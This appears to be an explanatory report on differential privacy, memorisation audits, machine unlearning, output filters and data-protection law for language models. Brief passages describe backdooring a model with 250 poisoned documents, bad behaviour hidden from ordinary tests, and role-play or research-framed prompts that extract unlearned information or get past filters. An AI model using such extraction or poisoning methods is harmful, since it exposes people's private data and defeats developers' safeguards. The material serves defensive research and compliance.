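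The noise then hides most of what remains of a single example's influence. For example, Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch and a σ of 0.61, according to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025). The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, so training used each sequence about four times, and one sequence could push the weights in a given direction by at most 4*C* in total. The noise in that direction adds up to about 0.61 × √100,000 ≈ 190*C*. A pattern that occurs in one sequence in 1,000 could contribute up to 52 million *C*. This calculation is rough because it ignores changes in step size and the way later steps correct earlier noise.

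A correctly labelled photo of the only hairless cat in the data has as little influence as an isolated error, so the model can't learn either one. Errors that many examples share, such as annotators regularly labelling one breed of cat as dogs, look like any other pattern, so the model still learns them.

Ding and colleagues proved that private training can still memorise irrelevant detail if ε is large enough. In their model of the problem, each image has a useful part, such as a car's wheel, and a random background. If ordinary training would memorise the backgrounds, private training does so too once

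$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{\text{SNR}^{\,1-q}}{n}$$

up to constants. Here SNR is the strength of the useful part divided by that of the background, *n* is the number of examples, and *q* > 2 describes the network's activation function. With *q* = 3, 1,000 examples and a background ten times as strong as the useful part, the threshold is only about 0.1. The network then fits its training data and does badly on new images. However, the proof leaves out clipping and concerns backgrounds, so it is weak evidence about how DP-SGD treats wrong labels in practice.

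### VaultGemma

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. No later model seems to have replaced VaultGemma, and research from 2026 still uses it as the test case.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold part of a long document or several short ones. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally repeat a fact that occurs in many. A person whose home address appears on 50 web pages therefore gets little protection.

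The guarantee weakens quickly when a sequence is repeated, because *k* copies multiply ε by *k*. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources were repeated fewer than three times. Seven copies would give an ε of 14, which is too high to limit anything of practical importance. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting all of a user's data as one unit is better when the developer knows which data belong to whom.

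The table compares VaultGemma's accuracy with that of a model of similar size trained without privacy and an OpenAI model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from other improvements in the newer model. Private training also takes a lot of computing, because it works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would otherwise choose. Each of VaultGemma's training updates used about 530 million tokens.

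Many developers instead apply DP-SGD only when they fine-tune an existing model. This takes less compute and usually gives a more accurate model, since the model has already learned general patterns from other data. But the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, and the model can still reveal whatever it memorised before fine-tuning.

### Who loses most from private training?

VaultGemma's large deficit on trivia would be expected if private training mainly suppresses rare information. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 124 were about AI products and related topics that mostly did not exist when GPT-J was first trained. They then had the model write articles from the titles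 and used another language model to check each claim against the original article.

Without private training, 37.7% of the claims about AI topics were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The last figure is slightly below the 32.9% that GPT-J reached before any fine-tuning. The difference at ε = 16 could have been due to chance, but human checkers also found more false claims in that model's articles. When the private models had failed to learn a fact, they wrote a false one instead of leaving it out. In a further experiment, a private model learned a fact only if it appeared several times, and under stricter privacy it failed to learn even facts that appeared much more often.

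A developer could easily miss this damage. On science articles, the private model often had better perplexity than the ordinary one but still got more facts wrong.

These experiments concern facts rather than groups of people, but Feldman and Zhang's work on image classifiers and the way clipping works both suggest a similar result for groups. Patients with a rare disease have the most to gain from privacy because their records are distinctive, yet a privately trained model may learn too little from those records to help them.

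### How developers test for memorisation

Useful privacy guarantees are hard to achieve, so most developers have to rely on tests. Before training, a developer can create a set of artificial records, called canaries, and add a random half of them to the training data. The other half shows how the model treats similar records it has never seen. After training, the developer can compute exposure scores, run membership attacks, and check whether the model completes the planted canaries or real passages from the training data.

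The canaries can also reveal mistakes in a private training program. Rearranging the limit on attacks, and ignoring δ, gives

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

If an attack identifies 20% of the planted canaries and wrongly flags 1% of the others, ε must be at least ln 20 = 3.0. A developer who claimed ε = 2 would then have to look for a fault, if there were enough canaries to rule out chance. A low result proves little, since a better attack might have identified more canaries. Tools for these audits are freely available. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a library that combines clipping, noise, the calculation of ε and audits during training.

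The main obstacle is the compute needed to train comparison models. The likelihood-ratio attack can need more than 100 of them, and each takes as much compute to train as the model under test. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, avoid this by comparing the model's output for the canary with its output for similar photos it was not trained on. If the canary is a cat photo labelled "dog", and the model gives "dog" a probability of 90% for it but about 1% for similar cat photos, the model has probably trained on the canary. The similar photos come from the test set or from an image generator. They must not be too similar, because a model that has memorised the canary may also answer "dog" for a near-copy. On images, this method was much stronger than earlier attacks that use a single model, and came closer to the strength of those that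 use comparison models.

Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, offer an estimate that needs even less computation, using only the losses on training and test data. In an image classifier, some test photos have a very high loss. Similar photos in the training set would too if the model had not memorised them. The share of test photos whose loss is higher than almost any training loss therefore indicates how many training photos are exposed. Across ten types of network and four datasets, the typical error in predicting the share of members that the likelihood-ratio attack would identify was 3.6 percentage points. For GPT-2 models, which need a different statistic, the error was 1.8 points. Errors of this size matter when the true rate is only 1 or 2%. A single figure for the whole model also can't show which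 people are at risk.

### What a clean test result can miss

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training passages. The model received 50 tokens of each and never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy reproduced some passages, although newer releases did so less often.

A random sample is a poor way to find rare memorisation. If a model trained on 13 trillion tokens had memorised one in 10 million of its 100-token training passages, that would be 13,000 passages. A test of a million random training passages would still have a 90% chance of finding none of them.

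In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested for memorisation where it was most likely, using 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. The privately trained VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model trained on similar data. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

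These results don't contradict Google's guarantee, because a guarantee of ε = 2 for one copy weakens to ε = 10 for five. However, Diwan and colleagues could not see VaultGemma's training data, and some of the endings may have been predictable. Their best example is a hash, a random-looking string of letters and digits. Given the first half, the model produced the second half correctly, which is very hard to explain without memorisation. They also asked the model for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the 200 answers matched real people, but Diwan and colleagues don't treat this as proof of memorisation.

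### Removing data from a trained model

If a developer discovers wrong or private data after training, the reliable remedy is to delete or correct the data and retrain from scratch. For a large language model, this can cost about as much as the original training. Strong differential privacy reduces the need to retrain, since the model already behaves almost as if any one record were missing.

Machine unlearning tries to reach a similar result by adjusting the existing model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the unwanted examples, so each step raises the model's loss on them. The loss has no upper limit, and too many steps can ruin the model's other abilities. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler method that works much like DPO with only a rejected reply. It makes the unwanted answer less likely than it was in the original model. Representation misdirection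 (RMU) disturbs the model's internal state when it processes the unwanted material. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and add instructions or examples to the prompt.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested several of these methods in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on information about 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. Prompt-based methods did badly in standard tests as the number of authors grew. Methods that changed the weights did better, and three of them produced models that answered ordinary questions almost like a model that had never learned about the forgotten authors.

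The researchers then used another language model to write trick questions about two forgotten authors and to revise the ones that failed. Some questions were presented as necessary for academic research, and others as role-play. The table shows how often the answers revealed forgotten information, as judged by a third model.

| Unlearning method | Answers that revealed information |
|---|---|
| None | 87.5% |
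| RMU | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 74.7% |
| NPO | 72.8% |

SimNPO and AltPO are variants of NPO. Microsoft publicised the findings on 30 November 2026 in the post *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026).

The figures probably overstate how much the models remembered. An answer counted as a leak if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a person who checked ten of these decisions agreed with seven. The researchers also did not compare the results with those of a model that had never learned about these authors. In the paper's main example, the model gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which could be guessed from the name. When the researchers simply translated the original questions into seven other languages and used a different measure, only 3% of the answers revealed anything. Still, the small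 difference between the models with and without unlearning is hard to reconcile with real forgetting.

### Evidence from inside the models

Tests that use a model's probabilities are more convincing because they depend less on lucky guesses. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an Anthropic study of 23 models from which developers had tried to remove dangerous hacking knowledge. Some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options. Anthropic then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities the models gave to the full answers. 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

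One of these models has about 460,000 neurons, and in several cases resetting a few dozen of them to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers. Some unlearning methods disrupted the model's computation whenever it processed text about hacking. Others let the model compute the answer, then suppressed that answer near the last layer, much as the small transformer that memorised wrong sums overwrote the correct ones.

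Private details can also survive unlearning. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering 97% of supposedly unlearned postcodes from the model's scores for the relevant tokens.

Further training can also bring information back. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models that had unlearned information with common methods quickly recovered it when researchers trained them on it again. This evidence is weaker, since any model can learn facts it is trained on. In a better test, an earlier experiment that 凤凰网 describes, researchers retrained models on some of the removed facts and then asked about others that the models couldn't infer from them. Accuracy on those other facts recovered to 88% of its original level.

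A model may also infer an unlearned fact from others that it retains. If it has unlearned where Anna works but retains the fact that she runs the only bakery in Sandvik, it can still produce the answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that indirect questions, which draw on such related facts, often recovered more than direct ones. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, therefore also remove selected supporting facts. This made forgetting more thorough in their tests, but it also deletes information that nobody asked to remove.

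*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that no standard test yet reliably distinguishes hidden knowledge from forgotten knowledge. A developer who must be sure that a record is gone should therefore retrain the model without it.

### When only some of the bad data is known

Even retraining fails if the developer has found only some of the bad examples. Suppose a faulty tool labelled 1,000 cats as dogs and the developer finds 300 of them. If the developer deletes those and retrains, the new model is still trained on 700 mislabelled cats. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to create a backdoor, so if a developer removed half of 500 poisoned documents and retrained, the model would probably still have the backdoor.

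Scattered random errors are easier to handle because the model memorises each one separately. Correcting 300 of them and retraining the model fixes those 300 and may help with similar photos.

When errors share a cause, the known examples are most useful for finding the others. The developer can check everything from the same annotator, website or tool, or train a classifier to find similar cases. Further training on corrected examples may also weaken the pattern the model learned from the other 700. An unlearning method that also affects similar examples is helpful here, although it does unwanted damage when used on private records. The model then needs testing on inputs that resemble the bad data, because the experiments with insecure code showed that training on good data can hide bad behaviour from ordinary tests.

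### Output filters

A developer can also filter the model's answers before users see them. The filter compares each answer with the training text, or searches the answer for patterns such as card numbers, and blocks any match. It works immediately and needs no retraining, so it is a sensible last barrier while the developer prepares a more lasting solution.

The model still stores the information, though. A user may get around the filter by asking for a translation, a paraphrase or a space between every two digits. Anyone who can download the weights can run the model without the filter. Blocking can also leak information, because if a filter stops only exact copies of the training text, a user who sees a passage blocked can infer that the model was trained on it.

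## What do data-protection and AI laws require?

Under European data-protection law, a model that has memorised someone's details can contain personal data, and that person may then have a right to have them deleted or corrected. Developers usually can't do this reliably without retraining the model. The same law already requires personal data to be accurate. The EU's AI Act adds a broader duty to limit errors in training data, but only for high-risk systems and not before December 2027.

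### When does a model contain personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified. It does not cover anonymous information, so a developer whose model counts as anonymous can store, share and run it without GDPR duties towards the people in the training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out a test for anonymity in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). National regulators are expected to follow the opinion closely, but courts can disagree with it.

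Some models can't be anonymous because their purpose is to give out personal data, such as a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice. For any other model trained on personal data, two probabilities must be insignificant:

- the probability that someone could extract personal data directly from the model
- the probability that the model's answers would reveal such data, whether or not the user was looking for it

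Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from a model, taking into account cost, time and likely advances in technology. A model that anyone can download therefore has to withstand more methods than a model that only a company's employees can use. An output filter can lower the probability that queries reveal personal data, but not the probability that someone extracts it directly from the model.

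The EDPB's test applies to every person in the training data, so a low average success rate for attacks isn't enough if a few records remain exposed. Even VaultGemma might fail the test for someone whose address appears on 50 web pages, because its guarantee covers only single sequences. The EDPB did not say how small a probability must be to count as insignificant, which leaves regulators a lot of discretion.

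### What evidence must developers keep?

A developer who claims that a model is anonymous must be able to prove it. The opinion lists evidence that regulators should look for, though no single item is decisive. The last column of the table draws on the experiments in earlier sections.

| Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Records of data sources, including web addresses, and of steps to remove personal data | Detectors miss some details |
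| Use of regularisation | It mostly slows memorisation |
| Use of differential privacy | Weak settings guarantee little, and repetition weakens the guarantee |
| Ratio of training data to model weights | It limits total storage but not the storage of any one passage |
| Results of extraction, membership and reconstruction attacks | A better attack might succeed |

The EDPB accepts a successful test only as evidence that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. The developer's records should also state who ran each test, when and how. If a regulator can't confirm from these records that the protection works, it can find that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability rule, even if nobody has extracted any data.

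If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, the EDPB considers that this breach should not affect the model's later use if the model is truly anonymous. If it isn't, another company that wants to use the model must first appropriately check whether it was trained lawfully.

Health data and other sensitive categories have stricter rules, and developers who scrape the web can't avoid collecting some. Jameson's *Mind the gap* describes draft EDPB guidelines from 2026 that would tolerate such collection if it were unintentional, hard to foresee and similar to what a search engine does. The developer would also have to take measures to prevent the data from spreading, a condition that would be hard to meet if the model readily reproduced patients' details.

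### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI) had reached the opposite conclusion in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). The authority argued that a language model splits "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which contains information about her. The model learns how often tokens follow one another, which the authority considered a fact about language. In earlier cases, the EU's highest court had classed items such as IP addresses and vehicle numbers as personal data, but those point to a particular person or their property.

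The authority concluded that merely storing a language model is not processing personal data. People could still demand access, correction or deletion for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model inside it. If a developer had trained the model unlawfully, that would not affect companies that used it later.

The argument about tokens is weak, because a model predicts each token from all the earlier ones. Suppose Mia Müller has an eight-digit phone number, one of 100 million possibilities, and a model gives it a probability of 50% after the words "Mia Müller's phone number is". If nothing else in the prompt or the general patterns of language points to that number, the model has memorised log₂(0.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 26 bits about her by Morris and colleagues' measure. No single token contains those bits, just as no single digit in a phone book contains a phone number. *Machine Learners Should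 Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that language models store facts, including personal data.

The Hamburg data protection authority's practical argument is better. Information counts as personal data only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks take expertise, and German law may prohibit some of them. One research team reported query costs of $200, but the authority objected that this left out the researchers' time and the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

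However, researchers need that comparison to prove memorisation scientifically, whereas an attacker can check a phone number by calling it. Attacks can also be easy. Two of the four commercial models that Ahmed and colleagues tested continued a novel at the first request. But few private details appear as often as a popular novel, so the effort of extracting them may well be disproportionate for most people in the data and small for a few. The law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position, treating the prompt as the means of identification and asking whether anyone is likely to use such a prompt in a given application. This is close to the EDPB's test.

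The Hamburg data-protection authority seems to have abandoned its position. Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public posts of European Facebook and Instagram users from 27 May 2025, and a consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop it. The court refused on 23 May (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Pesch (2025) cites two independent sources who said that the Hamburg authority expressly gave up its earlier view at the hearing. The authority's public guidance for users, *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), warned that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into models, but this is not a formal retraction, because data can influence a model without being recoverable from it.

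German regulators have not settled the matter since. The federal commissioner asked for views in 2025, and *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) summarises the 30 responses. Two thirds favoured judging each model by its risk, while a sixth thought language models are always anonymous and another sixth thought they never are. More than half of the responses came from business, so these shares are a poor guide to expert opinion. The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data-protection authorities, has listed the use of memorised data among the matters that may need new legislation.

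Copyright courts have considered a similar question, whether a model contains copies of its training data. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* discusses this alongside the Hamburg position. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine songs, which they had memorised and reproduced in response to simple prompts. The same month, the English High Court held in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy, because the model did not store the photographs. Both were first-instance rulings, based on different laws and evidence.

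### Can people have their data deleted or corrected?

People's data-protection rights apply to a model that contains personal data, as well as to its training set. Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted developers about these rights in 2024. Many developers said that retraining a model to remove one person's data was impractical and proposed output filters instead. The ICO replied in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* that filters may not be enough, since they leave the data in the model. It also said that developers who have no effective way to comply with requests may be processing data unlawfully.

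The right to deletion has exceptions. A developer who relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require consent, can refuse a deletion request if those interests outweigh the person's. According to the ICO, this exception does not apply to correction requests if the person has evidence that the data is wrong. A developer who can't find someone's data must explain why and let the person supply details that might help find it.

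On 8 October 2026, the ICO announced that ten large developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had changed their handling of personal data or promised to. Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the regulator accepted that removing someone's details from a trained model remained an open problem. In the German consultation, 76% of the views on this question favoured measures outside the model, such as filters, and only 4% considered machine unlearning usable, a caution supported by its weak results in tests.

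For now, a developer can delete the data from the training set, filter the model's answers and train the next model without it. Objecting before training gives people better protection. The Hamburg authority told Meta's users that an objection would stop future training on their posts, but could not undo earlier training and would not cover photos of them that other people had posted.

### Invented statements need a different remedy

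A model's wrong answer about a person may be memorised or invented, and the cause determines which remedy can work. The legal right to correction applies in both cases, because the EDPB counts inaccurate details that a model infers about someone as personal data.

| Answer about a person | Likely cause | Would deleting the source and retraining help? |
|---|---|---|
| Their real phone number | Memorised text | Usually, if the developer finds every copy |
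| A false accusation from a website | Memorised text | Usually, though the website needs correcting too |
| A false accusation that no source contains | Invention | No, because there is no source to delete |

A pending complaint shows how hard it can be to separate the causes. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It also correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's regulator, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the false statement and adjust the model.

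The model probably invented the murder story, since nobody has pointed to a source for it. It could have memorised the correct details, but it could also have guessed some of them. To find out, OpenAI could search its training data for Holmen's name. If it found a page about his family, deleting that page and retraining might remove the true details but leave a model that still makes up crimes. Private training wouldn't necessarily help either, because the privately trained models in Ramesh and colleagues' experiments invented facts they had failed to learn.

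OpenAI later let ChatGPT search the web for information about people, and according to noyb the chatbot then stopped calling Holmen a murderer. Web search can correct an answer without changing the model's weights, so the false statement could return when search is off. The Hamburg paper considers a similar case, in which a chatbot gives someone wrong information about themselves. It argues that models store no personal data, but that the person could still demand a correction of the output.

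### California's narrower right to deletion

Outside Europe, California amended its privacy law in September 2024 to state that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. A month earlier, Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) had warned that Hamburg's theory might lead American and European regulators in different directions. The amendment, which took effect in January 2025, resembles the EDPB's view but has no explicit test of how likely the output must be.

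The rights attached to that information are weaker than in Europe. California's law excludes much publicly available information, and its general right to deletion covers only data that a business collected from the person making the request. A customer could therefore ask a company to delete details they typed into its chatbot, but someone whose address a developer scraped from a public website might have no claim. US regulators can go further than individual requests and require a company to delete models trained on personal data, as the Federal Trade Commission did in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained face-recognition models on users' photos.

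### Must training data be accurate?

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so a clinic that records the wrong diagnosis for a patient has to correct the record whether or not it uses it to train a model. The GDPR does not cover a cat photo labelled "dog", because the photo is not personal data. The ICO considers that the accuracy needed from generative AI outputs depends on how they are used, according to Freeths' *ICO Launches Consultation on the Application of the Accuracy Principle*. A system that informs decisions about people has to be more accurate than one that writes fiction.

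Article 10 of the AI Act goes further by covering all the data used to develop a high-risk system, personal or not. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or grade exams, and safety components of certain regulated products. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The Act's introductory text explicitly applies this requirement to labels. Developers must also document how they collected, labelled and cleaned the data, look for gaps, and check for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination.

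The Act sets no maximum noise rate, and a single figure would be a poor measure because it doesn't show how errors are distributed. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 applications used to train a hiring tool have wrong labels. If the errors are random, about 3% of each group's labels are wrong. If all 300 fall on a group of 500 applicants who took parental leave, 60% of that group's labels are wrong, and the model will probably learn the error as a pattern. Automatic cleaning that deletes unusual records could also conflict with the requirement for representative data.

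Checking for such bias may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity. The AI Act allows this under strict conditions, and a 2026 amendment widened the permission, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act's introductory text also states that the demand for complete and error-free data should not prevent developers from using privacy-preserving techniques. This presumably allows a clinic to randomise some labels to protect its patients' privacy, even though this deliberately adds errors.

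Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not apply to a general-purpose language model by itself, though it would apply to a hiring tool built on one. The company that makes the tool may never see the language model's training data, so it could find it hard to comply.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one aim was to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need.

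The main international standard on data quality for machine learning, ISO/IEC 5259, defines measures of properties such as accuracy, completeness and balance, but lets each organisation decide what values are acceptable. European standards bodies have been preparing a separate standard on dataset quality for the AI Act. A system that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, so the wording of the dataset standard may determine how much label checking companies do.
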